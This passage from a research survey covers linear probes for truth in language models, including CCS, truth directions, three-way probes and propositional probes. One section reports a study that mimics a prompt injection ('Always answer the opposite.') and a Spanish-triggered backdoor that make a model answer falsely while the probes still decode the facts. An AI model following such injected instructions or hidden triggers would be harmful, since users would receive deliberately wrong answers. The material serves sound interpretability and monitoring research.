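Both texts in a CCS pair contain the same question and therefore the same proposition. "Paris is in France" is just as true in "Is Paris in France? No" as in "Is Paris in France? Yes". A direction that scored only this proposition would give the two texts equal probabilities, so its loss could be no lower than 0.2, which it would reach by giving every text a probability of 0.4, while a direction that scores the completed answer can get close to 0. Training therefore favors directions that score the answer over directions that score the content of the question, and CCS's success can't show that a model represents the truth of a proposition when someone is only asking about it.

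In a left-to-right model such as GPT-J, the hidden states of the two texts cannot differ before the answer.

An online post, *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, tested how much CCS depends on the answer being the last token. In GPT-J's last layer, adding a full stop made no difference, but adding "That's right!" or "Mark for this question:" made CCS much less accurate. The loss was smaller with activations from eight layers earlier. Logistic regression still worked at the last layer, so the information was present but CCS failed to find it. The additions did not affect the results for UnifiedQA. The post tentatively suggests that GPT-J's last layer mostly holds information for predicting the next token, which is often related to the truth of an answer that has just ended.

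The same post found that CCS directions are far from unique. Its author ran CCS 20 times, requiring each new direction to be at right angles to all the earlier ones, and accuracy fell only slightly. In UnifiedQA, removing the first CCS direction from the hidden states lowered a new probe's accuracy from 92% to 91%, whereas removing the difference of means lowered it to about 50%. Even random directions averaged 75% on some easy datasets, partly because the scoring allows labels to be swapped, so their accuracy is a fairer baseline for CCS than 50%.

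The subtraction in step 3 also has a weakness. After it removes the difference between "Yes" and "No", the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge, as *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out. Burns and colleagues note that CCS requires a model to be *actively* evaluating the truth of its input, and that it isn't clear when models do this. When a question has been answered, evaluating the answer should at least help the model predict the text that follows, because whether the answer is right affects what is likely to come next.

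### When probes and answers disagree

Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) asked in *Cognitive Dissonance* why probes often do better than the model's own answers. They compared the probabilities a model gave to possible answers with those from a linear probe trained on labelled examples. The probe's input was the final hidden state of the question with an answer attached.

The probes were more accurate than the models' answers, but largely because they were better calibrated. If a source is calibrated, the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Liu and colleagues sorted the disagreements into three types. In "confabulation", the model's answer has high confidence and the probe's has low confidence. In "deception", both have high confidence and they contradict each other. In "heterogeneity", the model and the probe do better on different questions. Liu and colleagues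 also trained GPT-2 XL further on correct question–answer pairs. Its answers were then better overall than those of a probe on the original model, though the probe was 1.7% more accurate on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages.

GPT-2 XL dates from 2019, so these results are weak evidence of how often current models and probes disagree. The design still matters for questions because the model's answer comes from its state before the answer, while the probe's verdict comes from its state after it. Some disagreements may therefore arise because a model recognizes a right answer more easily than it produces one, even if its state at the question encodes no answer that its output fails to express.

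### From statements to exam answers

CCS and the probes in *Cognitive Dissonance* were trained on answered questions. Bao and colleagues tested whether probes trained only on single statements also work on answered questions. They used Llama-3.1-8B and the same four kinds of probe as in their test of disjunctions.

The first set contains 50 questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Each question is paired with its correct answer and one wrong answer. A typical text lists four options and ends with "Answer: B". The second set contains questions from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, with 20 answers per question sampled from the model.

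The probes transferred to both sets, and did better when the prompt began with a few answered examples. On MMLU, it made almost no difference whether all five examples had correct answers or three of them had wrong ones. So the probes seem to score the latest answer, with the earlier ones serving as context. The transfer to MMLU is striking because the last token is only a letter, such as "B", which is neither true nor false by itself. The hidden state at that token can reflect truth only if the model has connected the letter to an option and the option to the question.

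Probes trained on MMLU itself generally had lower AUROCs than the probes trained on statements. This may be because a model can't correctly answer many of the exam questions, so the labels in that training set often don't match anything in its hidden states. Labels for simple statements about cities and animals would match more often.

On TriviaQA, Bao and colleagues also used a probe to filter the model's answers. Of the sampled answers, 55.29% were correct. The probe classified 80.26% of the answers as true, and 64.06% of those were correct. These figures imply that the filter kept about 93% of the correct answers and about 65% of the wrong ones.

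The model had produced those wrong answers itself, so it may well have represented many of them as true. Alternatively, answers may score higher than statements whether or not they are true, which would make a threshold learned from statements too lenient. The filtering figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Answers in conversations

In most of these tests, the text ends with the answer. In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens tested conversations that continue after it. They turned 5,202 true and false statements into three kinds of short conversation, each ending with an assistant saying something true or false. They made longer versions by adding small talk after the claim, then added a fixed closing phrase to copies of both the short and long versions. They ran the resulting 12 sets of conversations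 through Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct and examined layers 12 to 20.

Probes trained on plain statements worked quite well on the short conversations but very poorly on the longer ones. Probes trained on short conversations also failed on the longer ones, so the difference between a statement and a conversation wasn't the main obstacle.

Ichmoukhamedov and Martens subtracted a separate average for every topic in every format, so an offset can't explain this failure. The gap between true and false must have shrunk relative to the scatter, or moved to another direction. In their plots of the plane where the short conversations varied most, the longer ones covered a much smaller area, so low gain is probably part of the problem. But they only read the last token, which in the longer conversations was part of the small talk. The model might still have clearly encoded the claim's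 truth at the claim's last token.

Ending every conversation with a request to look for lies greatly improved transfer from short conversations to long ones. A control request to count letters also helped, but less. So some of the benefit came from giving all the texts the same ending, and the rest from the request to look for lies. Transfer among the short formats became slightly less accurate.

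*Not One Belief* (2026) examines what happens when the user responds to the model's answer. It fits a truthfulness probe after the first turn of a conversation, freezes it, and applies it to the same questions after the user speaks again. The design separates what the user is doing, such as asserting something, from the answer that the user's words contain. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's score moved with the answer that the model kept. This is consistent with a direction that tracks what the model currently accepts, and hard to reconcile with a fixed record of the facts.

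### Probing true and false at every layer

Poulis and colleagues made the most direct comparison between plain statements and the same statements with a request to judge them. Their results for surrounding words, described earlier, come from a larger study with nine tasks:

| Task | What the model has to do | Example | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| F0 | recall one fact | The city of Paris is in France. | 1,594 |
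| F1 | recall a fact and apply "not" | The city of Paris is not in Australia. | 1,594 |
| F2 | combine two facts with "and" | It is the case both that Paris is in France and that Dortmund is in Germany. | 1,594 |
| F3 | check two cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille. | 2,000 |
| F4 | count among five cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. | 2,000 |
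| F5 | count twice among six cities | Exactly 2 of these cities are in Germany and 1 is in Greece: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Berlin, Boston. | 2,000 |
| A1 | one operation | 37 + 15 = 52. | 1,000 |
| A2 | two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48. | 1,000 |
| A3 | three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13. | 1,000 |

False sums were off by between 1 and 10, so that they weren't obviously wrong. For each task, Poulis and colleagues trained a logistic regression probe on the final token at every layer, using 70% of the items. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers.

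For F0 to F3, the probes became almost perfect in the early to middle layers. For arithmetic and real counting, they detected truth much later and less clearly. Their performance dropped when lists grew from two cities to three, and lengthening the lists to five made little further difference. With two cities, the model can apparently check each one without counting. At layer 25, the truth direction explained 17% of the variation among the F0 statements but only about 1% among the F5 statements.

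The most interesting result for unasserted propositions is that, in layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on F0 scored nearly all the false negated statements of F1 above the true ones, with an AUROC of about 0. The same kind of probe was almost perfect on F0 from layer 4, and in the middle layers it worked on both.

Poulis and colleagues explain this with the two directions found by Bürger and colleagues, the general one (**t**_G) and the polarity-sensitive one (**t**_P). At layer 7, **t**_P explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and **t**_G about 10%. At layer 12, the one Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33%, and by layer 16 **t**_G explained more. If the two directions are at right angles and these shares are proportional to their squared lengths, the formula for the gain under negation gives

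(0.10 − 0.38) / (0.10 + 0.38) ≈ −0.58

at layer 7 and 0 at layer 12. The pair of directions that Bürger and colleagues described would then be a stage in the model's processing, not a permanent feature of how it represents truth.

"The city of Paris is not in Australia" is true, but the proposition it denies, that Paris is in Australia, is false. In layers 4 to 10 the direction gave such sentences low scores, as the content reading predicts, and in later layers it gave them high scores, as the whole-sentence reading predicts. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the early layers capture surface features. However, an AUROC near 0 for the whole sentence is an AUROC near 1 for the proposition inside it, so the early layers may represent the truth of that proposition. Statements about cities can't show whether they do or whether they only represent how closely the two names are associated. Either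 way, the same model can support different readings at different layers, so tests of questions and conditionals also need to cover more than one layer.

### What a request to judge changes

Poulis and colleagues then compared bare statements with statements placed in four prompts that asked for a judgement. One prompt asked whether the statement was correct, and another asked whether it was true or false. The other two asked whether the model could evaluate the statement, and one of these was worded for arithmetic. Each prompt ended with "Answer:", where the researchers read the activations.

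The directions from bare statements were mostly unlike those from requests. The two became almost perpendicular for F0 to F2 but grew more similar in the last layers for counting and arithmetic. Directions from differently worded requests were closely aligned.

The request also affected transfer. Probes trained on bare statements did worse when tested on statements with a request. The AUROC fell sharply at particular layers for F0 and F1, substantially throughout for F3 to F5, and moderately for arithmetic. But when both the training and test items included a request, some transfer between tasks improved. At layer 25, a probe trained on one-step sums had an average AUROC of 0.96 on F0 to F2 without a request and 1.0 with one. A probe trained on two-step sums transferred weakly without a request but reached 0.96 with one. Prefixes that didn't ask for a judgement, such as "Read the following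 sentence.", produced no such improvement.

Probes still transferred poorly to the harder counting tasks, whatever the prompt. In the two Gemma models, the request mainly improved transfer from counting to simple facts instead of from arithmetic to facts.

For simple facts, models apparently work out truth without being asked. Probes on bare statements were already almost perfect without any request, and adding a request sometimes delayed the truth signal to later layers or lowered its peak.

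The request seems to change what the model does with that value. Without "Answer:", as described earlier, a request leaves the direction nearly unchanged. So the model plausibly evaluates the statement much as usual and then, when an answer is due, converts the result into a verdict along another direction. This would explain why requests for "True" or "False" and for "Yes" or "No" gave similar directions. It would also explain why transfer from sums to cities improved, since a verdict can have the same form whatever the statement is about.

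The near-perpendicular directions are weaker evidence for two separate signals than they seem, because many different directions can separate the same items and logistic regression returns only one of them. The 20 perpendicular CCS probes illustrate this. Probes trained on bare statements also lost most of their accuracy on F0 and F1 only at certain layers. Comparing differences of means would be more convincing. The study also didn't examine the models' answers, so it doesn't show whether either direction affects their verdicts.

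### What the bare question means

None of this settles what happens at the end of "Is Paris in France?", where the text has neither an answer nor a statement to judge. The prediction depends partly on what a question means. On Frege's view, it contains the same thought as the statement, so its content is simply true. Many linguists instead follow the philosopher Charles Hamblin, who identified the meaning of a question with the set of its possible answers:

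"Is Paris in France?" = {Paris is in France, Paris is not in France}

Exactly one answer in this set is true. The same holds for "Is Paris in Spain?", so there is no reason to expect a direction that tracked the whole set to score one question above the other. In a variant due to the linguist Lauri Karttunen, a question denotes only its true answers, but each of these questions still has one. CCS rests on a similar idea, since Burns and colleagues require only that a question have two mutually exclusive answers.

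The two views can be combined. Answering "yes" to "Is Paris in France?" means that Paris is in France, so the question's wording must single out that answer over its negation, and a model could represent whether that answer is true.

Comparing "Is Paris in France?" with "Is Paris outside France?" can test whether a direction tracks the set of possible answers or the particular answer that "yes" would give. Both questions have the same two possible answers, but "yes" gives the true one for the first question and the false one for the second. A direction that tracks the set should score the questions alike, and a direction that tracks the "yes" answer should score them differently. The comparison has to use a layer where the direction handles negation correctly. In other layers, such as 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a high score for both questions might only reflect the association between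 Paris and France.

### A truth signal before any answer

Finding *some* truth signal at the end of a question would not be surprising. If a model answers immediately, its output depends on its last-layer state **h** there through

log [P(Yes) / P(No)] = **h** · (**u**_Yes − **u**_No)

where **u**_Yes and **u**_No are the fixed vectors that the model uses to score those two words, and **h** is the state after the model's final rescaling. Whenever the model would answer correctly, **h** therefore lies on the correct side along **u**_Yes − **u**_No. A new probe trained at that token could find this direction, and its success would show only that the model can answer the question.

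A more informative test would take the direction from plain assertions and apply it at the question mark, in the middle layers as well as the last. Even then, the signal might come from the model preparing to say "Yes". The content of any yes/no question is true exactly when "yes" is the right answer, so changing the question can't separate these two explanations, but changing the context can. In a list of questions with no answers, or in the indirect question "Anna wonders whether Paris is in France.", no answer is due next. If the direction kept its gain there, that would strongly support the content reading, because nobody would have asserted the proposition and the model would have no verdict to prepare. If the gain appeared only when an answer was due, the signal would more likely be part of answering.

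Experiments need to control for other signals at the same token. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) read activations after a question and before the first word of the answer, in three families of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. A linear probe trained on trivia questions predicted whether the model would answer correctly, and it also worked on other sets of factual questions. The probe's score correlated strongly with whether a model said "I don't know".

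This probe measures something like confidence. It should give high scores to both "Is Paris in France?" and "Is Paris in Spain?" if the model can answer both correctly. Its score could still be mistaken for a measure of truth if the model answers questions with true content more accurately, so a test needs pairs of questions that the model answers equally well.

Multiple-choice questions also let us study propositions before an answer is given, because the writer lists the options without endorsing any. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) trains probes to test whether a model encodes each option's correctness as it processes that option, and whether it represents the winning option before it answers. An earlier exploratory analysis of the main directions of variation had shown patterns consistent with a separation between correct and incorrect options. Testing whether a direction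 found on plain statements also separates the options would be closer to the disjunction test than to the test on bare questions, since each option is one of several alternatives.

*LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (2024) trains a separate probe for every token and layer on arithmetic problems. High accuracy at a position suggests that the model has computed the answer by then. Researchers could apply the same method to "Is Paris in France? Yes." to find out whether the truth value of the proposition first appears at "France", at the question mark or only at "Yes". At "France", the word order has already marked the sentence as a question. If new probes succeeded there while the assertion direction failed, the model would have computed the answer by that point but represented it differently from the truth of a claim. If both failed until "Yes", the likelier explanation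 would be that the model evaluates an answer only after it is given.

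## Statements that are neither true nor false, and why unasserted ones differ

A two-way probe can only label "Is Paris in France?" true or false, even if the model has not classified it as either. Some declarative statements raise the same problem. "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" contains two made-up names generated by a computer program, but the sentence still gets a score along the truth direction.

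In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) tested three two-way probes, including the difference of means and Bürger and colleagues' method, on made-up statements that are neither true nor false. The probes could abstain whenever a score didn't clearly fit either true or false statements, but they still often classified the made-up ones confidently as true or false. A high score for an antecedent is therefore weak evidence that the model has evaluated whether it is true. A drop in the score when "France" is changed to "Spain" would be stronger evidence.

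### A probe with three answers

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad define truth relative to K, the knowledge a model has acquired in training. For a statement φ and thresholds ζ and ξ:

- true: P(φ | K) ≥ ζ
- false: P(not φ | K) ≥ ξ
- neither: P(φ | K) < ζ and P(not φ | K) < ξ

They built three datasets, with "not" in about half of the statements:

| Dataset | True | False | Neither | Example of "neither" |
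|---|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | 2,768 | 2,732 | 1,752 | The city of Staakess is located in Marbate. |
| Medical indications | 2,961 | 2,942 | 1,000 | Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia. |
| Word definitions | 2,520 | 2,480 | 3,500 | Kharter is not a synonym of a greging. |

The made-up names imitate the letter patterns of real ones. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad checked them against databases and word lists, and searched the web for the places, drugs and diseases, to remove any that already existed.

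Their probe, sAwMIL (sparse-aware multiple-instance learning), reads every token, because nothing guarantees that a model carries the truth of a statement through to the last one. It treats the statement as a bag of hidden states. The label "true" then means that at least one token in the bag carries a truth signal, without saying which. Training has three steps:

1. Fit a linear classifier that picks out the most informative tokens in true statements and separates them from all other tokens.
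2. Label a token positive only if it scored near the top and belongs to the part that settles the statement's truth, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia." Label all other tokens negative.
3. Fit a new classifier to these labels.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad repeated this for false statements and for "neither" statements, then converted the three scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

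The probe can also abstain. For each possible label y, it calculates how badly the label fits:

misfit(y) = [1 − (p_y − the highest probability of any other label)] / 2

If the probabilities are 0.7 for true, 0.1 for false and 0.2 for neither, the misfits are 0.25, 0.8 and 0.75. The probe keeps a label if more than about 10% of a separate set of calibration statements fit their correct labels at least as badly. It gives an answer if exactly one label remains and abstains otherwise. This method, called conformal prediction, guarantees that the correct label is kept at least 90% of the time on average, but only for statements drawn from the same kind of material as the calibration set. If that set contained only plain statements, the guarantee wouldn't cover antecedents or questions.

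An antecedent that the probe labeled "neither" would resemble the made-up statements, while one on which it abstained might not resemble anything in the training data.

### How distinct the third signal is

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested 16 open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with about 3 to 14 billion parameters each. sAwMIL and an ordinary three-way classifier on the last token both did substantially better than the two-way probes with abstention. sAwMIL also transferred best to datasets it hadn't trained on. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that models encode a third signal, distinct from those for true and false.

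They also compared the direction for "true" with the direction for "false". If truth and falsehood were the two ends of one axis, these directions would be exactly opposite. Their measure, effective rank, is 1 for two directions on a single axis and 2 for two at right angles. It averaged 1.93 for sAwMIL and 1.73 for the last-token classifier. If we assume the usual definition of effective rank and directions of equal length, these values correspond to angles of about 120° and 145°. We would expect an angle of 120° if true, false and "neither" statements sat at the corners of an equilateral triangle.

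But sAwMIL's training could produce part of this result. Tokens such as "the" and "city" count as negative for all three classifiers, so the directions for "true" and "false" both have to separate the end of a statement from its beginning. This shared task makes the two directions more similar, regardless of how the model represents truth. The last-token classifier doesn't have this problem, so its angle of 145° is the better estimate. By that estimate, truth and falsehood are mostly but not completely opposed.

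To test whether the model uses the "true" direction, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad cut statements off just before the answer, as in "The city of Riga is in". They moved the hidden state along the direction and measured how much more this affected the probability of the correct ending than the probability of a random ending. In units of the remaining variation, the effect was 0.439 for sAwMIL, 0.411 for Bürger and colleagues' method and 0.155 for the difference of means. They didn't test the "neither" direction this way, so the evidence for the third signal comes from decoding alone.

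The third signal may also have little to do with truth. Every "neither" statement contains made-up names, and no true or false statement does. A classifier that only detected unfamiliar names would separate the "neither" statements from the rest, and it would also transfer from cities to medicines.

### Relabelling fiction and made-up statements

Fiction can help separate unfamiliarity from the lack of a truth value. "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean" describes no real city, but a model has probably read about Bikini Bottom. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) added such statements to the same three datasets and tested 21 models. They also used noise, which for the probes meant random vectors with similar statistics to real hidden states, and two sets of made-up statements, one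 imitating the letter patterns of real names and the other imitating those of fictional names.

They first trained a probe to separate true statements from everything else. Then they moved one group, such as the fictional statements, into the "true" class and trained the probe again. They counted how many actually true statements, held out from training, the first probe had classified as true and the second didn't. They call this proportion the retraction rate.

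The probes' retraction rates were below 2% for cities, 4% for medicines and 8% for words. Made-up statements often moved the boundary at least as much as fiction did, but which of the two moved it more varied between datasets.

The difference was much clearer in the models' answers. Dies and colleagues put 100 statements from one group at the start of a prompt, then asked whether a true statement was true, false or neither. For cities, the median retraction rate was 51% or 53% after made-up statements, depending on the set, and 27% after fiction. For words, it was 49% or 67% after made-up statements and 34% after fiction. However, the rate counts "false" and "neither" alike, and a hundred statements about places that don't exist might make "neither" seem the expected answer.

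Dies and colleagues attribute the difference to familiarity. To check this, they ranked the groups by the probability the models gave to the words completing the statements. True statements had the highest probability on average, followed by false statements, statements from fiction and made-up ones. In 15 of the 21 models, the true statements that lost their status also often involved rare or obscure concepts. Some of these statements had doubtful labels, such as "A violin is a string", which the data labels as true.

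For a difference of means, it's easy to see why an unfamiliar group might move the boundary further. If *m* relabelled statements with mean **μ**_new join *n* true ones with mean **μ**⁺, the mean of the "true" class moves by

m / (n + m) × (**μ**_new − **μ**⁺)

The shift is larger if the new group has more statements or lies further from the true statements, as unfamiliar statements may well do. The city data contain 2,768 true statements, 1,752 made-up ones in the first set and 700 fictional ones. Relabelling the made-up statements would move the mean 39% of the way towards them, while relabelling the fictional ones would move it only 20% of the way. A fair comparison needs groups of equal size. The prompts met this condition, since each began with 100 statements, but the groups that Dies and colleagues relabelled for the probes differ in size.

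### Truth value and assertion

These studies vary whether a statement has a settled truth value, but they present almost everything as a plain assertion. The two properties are independent, which gives four combinations:

| | Put forward as true | Not put forward as true |
|---|---|---|
| **Settled truth value** | Paris is in France. | If Paris is in France, … / Is Paris in France? |
| **No settled truth value** | Staakess is in Marbate. | If Staakess is in Marbate, … / Is Staakess in Marbate? |

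Both studies tested only asserted statements. Their made-up statements are asserted but have no settled truth value, whereas a proposition can be true or false without being asserted. A probe that recognizes the made-up statements therefore won't necessarily recognize unasserted ones.

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, come closest to filling the right column. They trained sAwMIL on sentences of the form "Given x, P." in 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They labelled each sentence by an account of conditionals due to Cooper and Cantwell, on which a conditional has the truth value of its consequent unless the antecedent is false:

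| Antecedent | Consequent true | Consequent false | Consequent neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | neither |
| neither | true | false | neither |
| false | neither | neither | neither |

The 6,750 training sentences are spread evenly over the nine combinations, so five ninths of them are labeled "neither". That label covers both "Given Paris is in Spain, Oslo is in Norway", where the antecedent is false, and "Given Paris is in France, Staakess is in Marbate", where the consequent is made up.

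A probe could score well on such data without using the antecedent. If it always gave the conditional the same label as its consequent, it would be right in seven of the nine combinations, or 78% of the time. Only a higher accuracy would show that it used information about the antecedent.

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad also had a different purpose. They wanted to know how often a model still supports P when x comes first, and they chose as x only statements that the model didn't appear to disbelieve. Clearly false antecedents therefore occur in training but play little part in the results. For cities, the typical model's support for P stayed above the threshold for 88% of these statements. Most of the other 12% were presumably irrelevant to P, since they were about other cities or made-up ones. Schouten and colleagues' probes responded similarly to irrelevant premises.

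"Given" is a poor substitute for "if". Someone who says "Given that Paris is in France" normally accepts that it is, as they would if they said "because". Many of these antecedents may therefore belong in the left column.

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad also trained a nine-way probe on sentences of the form "x and P.", with separate labels for the two halves. Applying the same labels to sentences of the form "If x, P." would show whether the model still represents the antecedent's truth value at the end of the conditional.

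### What the probe would return for "If Paris is in France"

If a three-way probe is trained only on plain statements and then applied to the antecedents of conditionals, using only the text up to the comma, its output depends on what its third class means.

If "neither" means "no truth value", the probe should return "true" for "If Paris is in France", because the proposition is true whether or not anyone asserts it. If "neither" means "unknown to the model", as Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad define it, the probe should also return "true", because the model has learned that Paris is in France.

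The probe should return "neither" for unasserted statements if "neither" means "not put forward as true". But the made-up statements in the training data were put forward as true, so that definition is too narrow. The third class would have to cover every case in which the model has no claim to accept or reject, either because it has no information about the statement or because the text doesn't assert it.

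| Input | No truth value | Unknown to the model | Unknown or not put forward as true |
|---|---|---|---|
| If Paris is in France, | true | true | neither |
| If Paris is in Spain, | false | false | neither |
| If Staakess is in Marbate, | neither | neither | neither |
| A plain statement about a real village that the model has never read about | true or false, at random | neither | neither |

Antecedents about Paris distinguish the third meaning from the first two, and obscure facts distinguish the first from the second. Plain statements about Paris and Staakess can't distinguish any of the three, because the answers are the same under each meaning.

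Even if the probe classifies both Paris antecedents as "neither", the model may still distinguish the true one from the false one. The word "if" might only shift both towards the made-up statements (an offset), without shrinking the difference between them (a loss of gain). Researchers should therefore also compare the scores behind the classifications. If "France" still gets a higher score for "true" than "Spain" does, the model still encodes whether the content is true, despite the "neither" result.

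Reading every token also creates a problem for questions. In Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad's version, a sentence's score for each class is the highest that any of its tokens gets. "Paris is in France?" has the same hidden states as the assertion through the word "France". If the assertion gets its highest score for "true" at that word, the question's score for "true" can't be lower. The question mark could change the verdict only by raising the score for another class. A drop in the score for "true" at the question mark would show up only if that token were read separately.

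### Training on unasserted propositions without learning "if"

A natural next step is to add antecedents and questions to the training data, but they need labels. One option is to label them by content, so that "If Paris is in France" counts as true, "If Paris is in Spain" as false and "If Staakess is in Marbate" as neither. With equal numbers of each, the word "if" would not predict the label. A probe that succeeded on new examples would show that the truth of unasserted propositions can be decoded, but it would not show what the original third class meant.

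The other option is to label every unasserted proposition "neither". The word "if" then predicts the label perfectly, and a probe could label every antecedent correctly without any information about assertion. Reading only the end of the antecedent wouldn't prevent this, because the hidden state at "France" can contain information about an earlier "if". Bao and colleagues' control with random weights would help detect such a probe. Even an untrained model gives different words different vectors, so a probe that only detects "if" would probably still work on it.

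A better test separates the word from the lack of assertion:

| | Asserted | Not asserted |
|---|---|---|
| **With "if"** | If you are planning a trip, Paris is in France. | If Paris is in France, … |
| **Without "if"** | Because Paris is in France, … | Suppose Paris is in France. |

Researchers could train the probe on the "if" antecedents, labelled "neither", and the "because" antecedents, labelled "true" or "false" according to their content, then test it on the other two sentences. A probe that had learned to detect the word "if" would return "neither" for the sentence about planning a trip and "true" for the one with "suppose". If the probe had instead learned to detect a lack of assertion, the two answers would be reversed.

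## Truth within a text: stated facts, pretence and role play

A model can judge "Paris is in France" from what it learned in training, but if Greg is a character invented for a single passage, the only reason to count "Greg is a nurse" as true is that the writer asserts it. If the writer instead asks "Is Greg a nurse?", the passage doesn't establish whether he is. So a probe for facts of this kind has to distinguish assertions from questions, or it will label propositions as true when the writer has only asked about them.

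### Decoding "Greg is a nurse"

In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) decoded such facts from Tulu-2-13b, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions. Each passage stated the country, job and favourite food of two people, for a total of six propositions. Their *propositional probes* return a list of propositions such as WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and LivesIn(Greg, Peru).

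Feng and colleagues decoded the words first and then worked out which belonged together. A separate probe for every proposition would be impractical, since 50 names and 50 jobs already give 2,500 combinations.

For the first step, they trained four linear probes, one each for names, countries, jobs and foods. At every token, the job probe returns the job with the highest score, or nothing if no score passes a threshold.

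The second step relies on an earlier finding, that the hidden state at a name or an attribute is roughly the sum of two vectors:

**h**(Greg) = **f**(Greg) + **b**₁  **h**(nurse) = **g**(nurse) + **c**₁

The vectors **f** and **g** depend on the word, while the *binding vectors* **b**₁ and **c**₁ depend only on which pair the word belongs to, so if Laura is a physicist, "Laura" and "physicist" get **b**₂ and **c**₂. To find where these vectors lie, Feng and colleagues moved the binding vectors of both pairs to their midpoint, after which the model did no better than chance at matching names to attributes. They then calculated which small changes to the vectors for a name and an attribute would together make the right answer more likely again. The 50 most important directions, out of 5,120, form the *binding subspace*. Within it, "Greg" should be more similar to "nurse" than to "physicist",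 and the probe assigns each attribute to the most similar name.

When Feng and colleagues swapped two people's hidden states within this subspace, the model swapped the people's attributes in its answers. The similarity also grouped the words correctly when one sentence gave two people's countries in order, with "respectively" at the end, so it doesn't just reflect which words share a sentence. It was less reliable with three people, where it didn't clearly separate the second from the third.

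Feng and colleagues trained the probes on simple template sentences and tested them on new template sentences, on short stories with the same facts, and on Spanish translations of the stories. They compared the probes' results with the model's own answers to questions about each passage. The table gives the share of passages with all six propositions right, then the average overlap, which is the number of propositions in both the decoded and the correct list divided by the number of distinct propositions across the two lists. If a probe's only mistake was to swap the two people's jobs, the lists would share four of eight distinct propositions, an overlap of 0.5.

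| Passages | Probes | Model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Templates | 97%, 0.99 | 100%, 1.00 |
| Stories | 55%, 0.90 | 93%, 0.98 |
| Spanish stories | 26%, 0.78 | 40%, 0.78 |
| Templates after "Always answer the opposite." | 98%, 0.99 | 7%, 0.49 |
| Stories after the same instruction | 55%, 0.90 | 4%, 0.48 |
| Spanish stories, model trained to answer them wrongly | 9%, 0.68 | 0%, 0.00 |

The instruction to answer the opposite imitates a *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in a text that the model will read. The last row imitates a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, which here was the Spanish language. In both settings, the probes recovered much more of the passage than the answers did. The third setting tested gender bias with passages that specified which of two people was male and which was female, sometimes against the stereotype for their jobs. Both the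 answers and the probe were less accurate when the facts went against the stereotype, but the probe's accuracy fell much less. Since the probe was affected at all, some of the bias seems to affect how the model links the words in the first place.

### Linked words without an assertion

Feng and colleagues conclude that a model often represents a text faithfully even when it answers unfaithfully. That is reasonable for their passages, which assert all six propositions, but their method may be unsuitable for propositions that a text doesn't assert. The method may be robust because a model has to represent which job is Greg's even to give the opposite of it. But the model also has to link "Greg" with "nurse" to process "Is Greg a nurse?", "Greg is not a nurse" or "If Greg is a nurse, he works nights", so the method may not distinguish these from a statement that Greg is a nurse.

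The matching procedure makes this worse because it always assigns a detected attribute to some name. Suppose a text contains only the question "Is Greg a nurse?", and the probes detect both "Greg" and "nurse". The procedure picks the most similar name, and Greg is the only one, so it must output WorksAs(Greg, nurse), however low the similarity. It would avoid this error only if a probe missed one of the two words, and there is no obvious reason why a question would make the model stop representing "nurse" as a job.

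The main experiments don't include questions, negations or suppositions, so they don't show how often this happens. Rewriting the templates to include them would make it easy to measure. A similarity threshold could also help, but only if models bind words less strongly in questions than in statements.

Yes/no classifiers are a more promising fix. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, the early study of truth according to a text, also forced a choice in one task, where its probe selected exactly one final state for each beaker of coloured liquid. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) instead trains 100 classifiers, one per object, at the tokens that name a box. For an empty box, all 100 should return "no". Classifiers for Greg's job could likewise all return "no" when the text doesn't state it. According to the same study, this design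 can inflate a probe's accuracy, because most objects are absent from any given box and a probe that always returned "not present" would usually be right.

It also found that Llama-3.1-70B does not encode the contents of all the boxes in the hidden state at the final token. It would therefore make sense to look for information about Greg in the hidden state at the next mention of his name. In "Is Greg a nurse? Greg lives in Peru." and "Greg is a nurse. Greg lives in Peru.", the second "Greg" is the same word in the same role, and by then the model has processed the whole question or statement.

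### A readout of content and attitude

Even a perfect list of propositions would not show how the model or the writer uses them. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) argues that researchers interpreting AI systems should recover *propositional attitudes*, such as believing, wanting or supposing something to be so. Knowing which concepts are active is not enough, since "kill" and "humans" occur in both "Kill humans" and "Don't kill humans". Knowing the proposition isn't enough either, because a system might represent the same one as a goal, a belief or a supposition and behave very differently in each case.

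He proposes a long-term goal called *thought logging*, a running list of a system's most relevant attitudes. A log for "Greg lives in Peru. If Greg is a nurse, he works nights." might contain:

- Judge: Greg lives in Peru.
- Suppose: Greg is a nurse.
- Judge: If Greg is a nurse, he works nights.

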